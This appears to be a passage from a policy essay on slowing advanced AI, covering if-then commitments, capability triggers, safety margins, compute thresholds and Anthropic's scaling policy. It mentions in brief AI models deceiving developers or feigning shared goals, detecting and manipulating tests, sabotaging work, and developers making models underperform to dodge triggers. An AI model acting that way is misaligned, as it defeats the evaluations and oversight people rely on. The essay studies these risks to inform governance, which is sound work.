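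A third objection is that development will move elsewhere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone for long, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China, such as the one the AI Futures Project proposes. It also assumes that racing preserves America's lead. If Lifland and colleagues are right about theft, China could soon obtain a breakthrough made in California.

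### Resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to making a slowdown the main defence. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the human and organisational obstacles to its effects. In their view, many AI company leaders see the potential but neglect the obstacles, because they expect superintelligence to overcome them. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption, so they concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's abilities. Other people see the obstacles and try to protect existing institutions from any disruption, even where AI would do better. The "missing quadrant" is the position that takes both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

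Kapoor and colleagues argue for a broad set of defences centred on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available, so a defence that works only while dangerous AI does not exist, or while only a few groups have it, is likely to fail. A power company that can run its grid without AI is safer whether the threat is a hacker, a faulty update or a system that nobody can control.

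The kinds of harm forecasters expect give this view some support. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. The most commonly expected causes were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and better-protected infrastructure would help against both. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

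People who want a pause can reply that resilience takes time. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues believe, hospitals and power companies will probably be slow to adopt defences too, and an attacker does not have to wait for them. Resilience also offers little protection against an AI that can plan around every defence.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such a system is as close as the pause camp thinks. They tested AI agents on open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The results are useful evidence about current models but can't rule out rapid improvement next year, so the team plans to repeat the tests.

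The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". A slowdown helps only if people use that time well, and improving resilience is one of the best ways to use it. A government could therefore pay for resilience now, which is worthwhile whenever AI arrives, and slow AI down later if necessary. The two sides would still disagree about whether there is time to build resilience first.

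### Getting companies and countries to agree

Even companies that want a slowdown may be unable to start one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the choice facing someone who could let AI begin designing its own successors while a rival faces the same decision. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is zero if both companies hold back, 20% if one goes ahead and 25% if both do. Going ahead alone adds 20 points of risk, but joining a rival that is going ahead adds only five and avoids being left behind. A company that wants a slowdown might therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and go ahead if it doesn't.

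Competition law makes it risky for the companies to solve this by agreeing among themselves. Rivals who agree to delay their products may break the same laws that forbid price fixing, since both harm customers. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on the 18th of that month, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Before the lawsuit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

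Altman is right about much of the work, because a company can test and delay its own models without anyone's permission. But it can't safely agree with a competitor on how long both will wait, and such an agreement is what would end the race. A waiver might also give cover to companies that want to protect their profits. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that slowed every company equally would largely avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to make a deal with each other.

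No government can impose such a law on another country's companies. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American companies' campaign a "Cold War tactic". In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties. Inspectors can count missiles and probably large data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little physical evidence for them to check.

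*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries might still accept a moratorium out of self-interest, because a government that expects to lose control of superintelligence gains nothing by building it first. The argument works only if the US and Chinese governments both expect to lose control, and Bessent evidently considers falling behind China the greater danger. Evidence about the risk would make an agreement more likely if both countries trusted it, which is another reason to pay for testing early.

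### Chance, harm and reversibility

Making the rules one step stricter is worthwhile when the odds of early arrival, *p*/(1 − *p*), are greater than the loss the step adds if AI arrives late divided by the loss it avoids if AI arrives early. Halving the added loss therefore strengthens the case for the step as much as doubling the avoided loss.

This makes reversibility very valuable. In the table, pace limits add a loss of 17 if AI arrives late, so they are justified only if the chance of early arrival is at least 59%. If the government could lift the limits as soon as it became clear that AI would arrive late, halving that loss, the threshold would fall to 41%. If the limits stayed in force long after they were needed, doubling the loss, it would rise to 74%. Someone who doubts that governments ever repeal rules should therefore require much stronger evidence of early arrival than someone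 who trusts them to do so.

Estimates of the harm vary even more than estimates of the date. The three invented forecasters put the chance of early arrival at anywhere from 5% to 60%, a factor of 12. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if it progressed rapidly, and 10% by 2100. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the chance of catastrophe was 75%. These figures cover different events and periods, so they are not strictly comparable. But two people who agreed about the date could still disagree about how strict the rules should be because they estimated the harm differently.

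A wide range of dates is not enough to decide how strict the rules should be, because it does not show how likely AI is to arrive by each date within the range. Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance that it arrives by 2100. The first gives a 12% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028, and the second gives 45%. Their ranges are identical, but on the table's figures the first should support rules no stricter than testing, while the second should also support licensing.

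## Writing rules that tighten or relax on evidence

People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can still agree on what its developer should have to do when it does. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) calls such an agreement an if-then commitment. If an AI model has a certain capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. People who think the capability is close can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away can expect the commitment to require little more than regular tests until then.

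A trigger is useful because it changes the estimated chance that AI will arrive early. Weighting the three invented forecasters equally gave a 28% chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2028, which justified mandatory testing but nothing stricter. Suppose officials check a trigger in 2027, while there is still time to act, and it goes off in 80% of the cases where AI will arrive early and 20% of the cases where it won't. If it goes off, the chance of early arrival rises to (0.28 × 0.8)/(0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.2), or 61%, just enough to justify limits on the pace of development. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 9%, where testing roughly breaks even.

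A poor trigger is of little use. If it goes off in 60% of early cases and 40% of late ones, the chance of early arrival rises only to 37% when it goes off and falls only to 21% when it doesn't. On the earlier figures, the government should require testing and nothing stricter at either probability, so the trigger doesn't change its decision.

### What to measure, and at what level

Karnofsky's main example is AI that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests setting the threshold at a more than 10% chance of success for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Nobody can test this directly by giving such people the AI and comparing them with a control group, because the experiment would involve making the weapon. Testers can substitute a harmless organism about as difficult to work with, but this is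 slow and expensive. They can also ask the AI questions about biology and chemistry, which is what most of them were doing in 2024.

The tests that take little effort to run are easier than the real task, so an AI that fails them would be a poor adviser, but one that passes might be too. As models improve and pass all of these tests, the results stop providing evidence of safety. Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem in February with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

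Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers based on general AI progress: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long wait for advanced AI.

The first is easier to define, though in May 2026 METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The second depends on what people count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, while METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had only about doubled. A trigger based on code output would therefore have gone off much sooner than one based on progress. Only the companies can do this counting, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the results.

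Company frameworks mostly use dangerous capabilities as thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers AI that people rely on so heavily that it could plausibly sabotage their work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, and a fourth covers automated research. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six candidates for such thresholds.

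### The safety margin

Safeguards take time to build, so the trigger has to sit below the dangerous level. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the safeguard takes *L* months to put in place, the trigger should be at this fraction of the dangerous level:

2<sup>−*L*/*d*</sup>

If a safeguard takes twelve months to put in place and the capability doubles every four months, the capability will double three times before the safeguard is ready, so the trigger for starting work must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every seven months, it will double only about 1.7 times, and the trigger can be set at about three tenths of that level.

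Suppose the danger starts when AI can do a three-week software project (120 working hours) with an 80% success rate. The trigger would then be 15 hours on the faster trend and 37 hours on the slower one. The longest 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. On the faster trend, it would reach 15 hours around February 2027.

Choosing the wrong trend can make the safeguard early or late. If a government sets the trigger at one eighth and the doubling time turns out to be seven months, the safeguard is ready nine months early. If it sets the trigger at three tenths and the doubling time turns out to be four months, the safeguard is five months late. The lower trigger is therefore the safer choice unless maintaining the safeguard early is very expensive.

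Gaps between tests use up some of the margin. In 2024 Anthropic went from testing every three months to every six, to avoid rushed work. If a model crosses the trigger just after a test, a developer that tests every six months could start six months late. Allowing for that delay extends the 12 months to 18 and lowers the trigger from one eighth to about one twenty-third.

Developers may not know how much further they can safely scale their models. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that its models could be scaled up considerably before they became dangerous. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict such buffers.

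The formula also shows that legislators can't wait for a trigger before starting a law that takes four years. On the faster trend, twelve doublings would occur in that time, so the trigger for the three-week project would have to be a task of less than two minutes. On the slower trend, it would be about an hour. AI had passed both by May 2026. Legislators therefore have to pass the law first and write the trigger into it, so that only the last steps wait for the evidence.

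### Who measures, and what follows

Developers currently do much of the testing themselves. They have the best access to their models, but they have a reason to find nothing. A weak test can also miss a real ability, because a model may do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It also warns in its current policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

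Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper concludes that if-then commitments will probably succeed only if qualified outside auditors emerge and governments back the commitments with regulation. In 2024 he thought regulation might be possible in about two years. California and New York have since passed laws, but *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, describes them as essentially requiring documents similar to those companies already published voluntarily. The laws make the documents compulsory but still leave companies much freedom to choose their own triggers.

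The companies' early frameworks differed in how much of the response to a risk was automatic. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI's framework in 2024 barred the company from releasing any model still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards were added, and from further developing any model still rated above "high". Google DeepMind's framework let the company choose safeguards case by case.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic responses and want these indicators to prompt a reassessment instead. AI has already crossed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

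*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It lists commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI seemed to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. AI models have now met, or nearly met, all of the listed conditions, so the essay argues that companies should pause.

Some of the old thresholds that AI has crossed may have been bad guesses about what would be dangerous, as chess was a bad guess about what would require general intelligence. People may also have become used to something that should still worry them. The crossing alone doesn't show which of these happened, but it would be easier to tell if whoever set a threshold had written down why it mattered.

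As a middle course between an automatic restriction and a mere discussion, a law could make a stricter rule take effect 60 days after the trigger is met unless officials publish their reasons for stopping it. Officials could still correct a false alarm, but they could not block the rule by doing nothing.

### When the rule ends

A law that imposes a strict rule should also say when the rule ends, because a government needs less evidence that advanced AI will arrive early to justify a rule it can lift promptly.

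A fixed expiry date has the same weakness as a fixed start date, because the rule may lapse just before it is needed. Relaxing the rule in response to evidence avoids this. For example, strict duties could lapse if the longest 80% time horizon has not doubled in 18 months. METR's trends imply two to five doublings in that period, so the absence of even one would be strong evidence of a slowdown, provided the tests could still measure the best models.

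Karnofsky also describes an escape clause that lets a company drop its commitments if a rival without similar ones is close to building more capable models. This protects careful companies from being overtaken, but it also lets them drop their safeguards when the race is closest, which may be when the safeguards matter most.

The best-known example of a rule that loosened on evidence comes from biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria altered in this way might spread disease. In February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines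 in 1976. The guidelines required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them, and prohibited a few experiments.

Researchers then tested the feared harms and found, for instance, that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonised the human gut poorly. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

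This worked partly because scientists could study the danger safely in sealed laboratories, and because the NIH funded much of the research and could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the rules. By contrast, private companies fund most advanced AI, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. The case also shows only that rules can loosen when a danger turns out to be small, not that they would have tightened in time if the danger had been real.

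### Computing power as a trigger

Some AI laws set rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's 2025 law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Computing power is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and it is harder to dispute than the result of a capability test.

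The weakness of a computing threshold is that it measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, the rate Anthropic's policy uses as an illustration. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using a twenty-seventh of the computing, about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and fall well below the EU's line. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push a growing number of ordinary models over it.

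Winter and Bullock give a similar example about training costs. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and later training, so the comparison exaggerates the fall in costs, but a company could still have built a model near the frontier without being covered by the bill.

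Both laws provide for updates. The European Commission can change the Act's figure through secondary legislation as algorithms and hardware improve, and can designate a model below that figure on other grounds, such as its number of users. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature, so updates should be slower there than in Europe.

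For this reason, Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency set the definitions, though they accept that agencies are less accountable than legislatures. Even the EU can't adjust everything this way. The Act regulates models, not the companies that make them, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. Computing power probably works best as an easy first filter for deciding which models to test, with the test results determining which duties apply.

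### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of its own most important triggers, the threshold for automated research. Its policy sets two ways to cross that threshold. One is AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. The rate must be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also plausibly be due largely to automation, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

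The policy's wording, "observe or expect", proved important. At the start of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR published its assessment, with much of the evidence redacted, Cotra read the report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

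It makes sense for a company to act on what it expects, because if it waits until it has seen its pace double, it will have lost the time it needed to prepare. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and another company with the same data could honestly expect something else. Anthropic also made the declaration to investors, who might treat rapid progress as a warning or as a reason to buy, so its motives are hard to infer from the filing.

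People could have disputed even the observation, because it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can measure directly. Anthropic had already rewritten the definition in April because readers could take it to mean that researchers had become twice as productive.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems will search for suspicious behaviour, and risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews. Its plans do not include a pause. The policy also recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that even a well-funded state or the developer's own chief executive could not use its AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

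The consequences used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic promised in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company dropped that approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also said this had not yet happened.

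Anthropic's argument may be right, and the company remains free to pause. But it rewrote the policy two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out having reached its research threshold, and nine months before declaring the new threshold met. This is the clearest case so far of a company softening the consequences of reaching a threshold as it got closer to doing so. A company can revise a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and this one has had nine versions in less than three years. A law would be harder to weaken, though lawmakers face some of the same competitive pressure.

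### Radical optionality

If a trigger gives a year's warning and institutions take several years to build, most of the work has to happen before the trigger goes off. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue this in an essay published in April 2026 by their employer, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026), presents the strategy as a response to the fear that overregulation will stifle innovation and too little regulation will be disastrous. Their colleague Mackenzie Arnold put forward the same strategy in an earlier talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also titled *Radical Optionality*.

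Under this strategy, a government avoids heavy rules for now and builds the capacity to impose them well. It requires companies to report on their models, protects employees who report dangers, pays for testing and sets up secure ways to share what it learns. It can also write conditional rules in advance. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be negligible. They say one reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

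The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on this capacity. They argue that even a 5% chance of making the transition to transformative AI go better would repay the cost a thousand times over. That reasoning could justify almost any programme. It also counts only wasted money, although few people can test advanced AI and a government that hires them takes them away from other work. But the basic proposal doesn't need such an extreme argument. With the hypothetical losses used earlier, disclosure and testing were worthwhile whenever the chance of early arrival was above about 9%.

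Winter and Bullock would hold back heavier rules because governments have been bad at predicting technology. Personal computers almost immediately made a 1992 US law on home recording mostly obsolete, while the country's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better. These examples support caution about detailed rules, but neither technology could have caused a catastrophe before legislators had time to respond.

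The two also accept that preparation may one day stop being enough. Lifland and colleagues, who called for a pause in November, think it already has. The strategy is most useful to someone who thinks there are still a few years left to build the necessary institutions, and it leaves open who should decide that the time for preparation is over.

### Gaming and sudden jumps

A developer that wants to avoid a trigger can postpone a test, put little effort into getting good results from the model, or train the model to do badly on questions known in advance. Secret questions and independent testers make this harder, but they don't constrain a developer that never accepted the rule. Karnofsky concedes that partial enforcement could therefore put responsible companies at a disadvantage.

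Sudden jumps in ability are a harder problem because they can make the system fail even when the people running it are honest. The margin calculation assumes smooth growth, but abilities increase in steps with each new model. If a company's new model is eight times as capable as its last, the old one can be just below a trigger set at one eighth of the dangerous level while the new one is almost at that level. Work on a safeguard that takes twelve months to build would then start about twelve months late. Testing models repeatedly during training would catch some jumps in time, but only if the company is prepared to stop training when it finds one.

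Growth may also speed up after officials have set the trigger, especially if AI is automating AI research. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a safeguard that takes twelve months would need a trigger at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. A rule could lower the trigger whenever measured growth accelerates, but past a certain speed the only remedy is to make the safeguard take less time.

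Triggers also cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. Karnofsky adds in his Carnegie Endowment paper that triggers suit single catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which governments may have to notice and deal with as they appear. Some safeguards, such as Karnofsky's example of protecting a model's files from thieves, help against many dangers, including unforeseen ones. A developer that expects to need such protection has little reason to wait for a trigger before starting.
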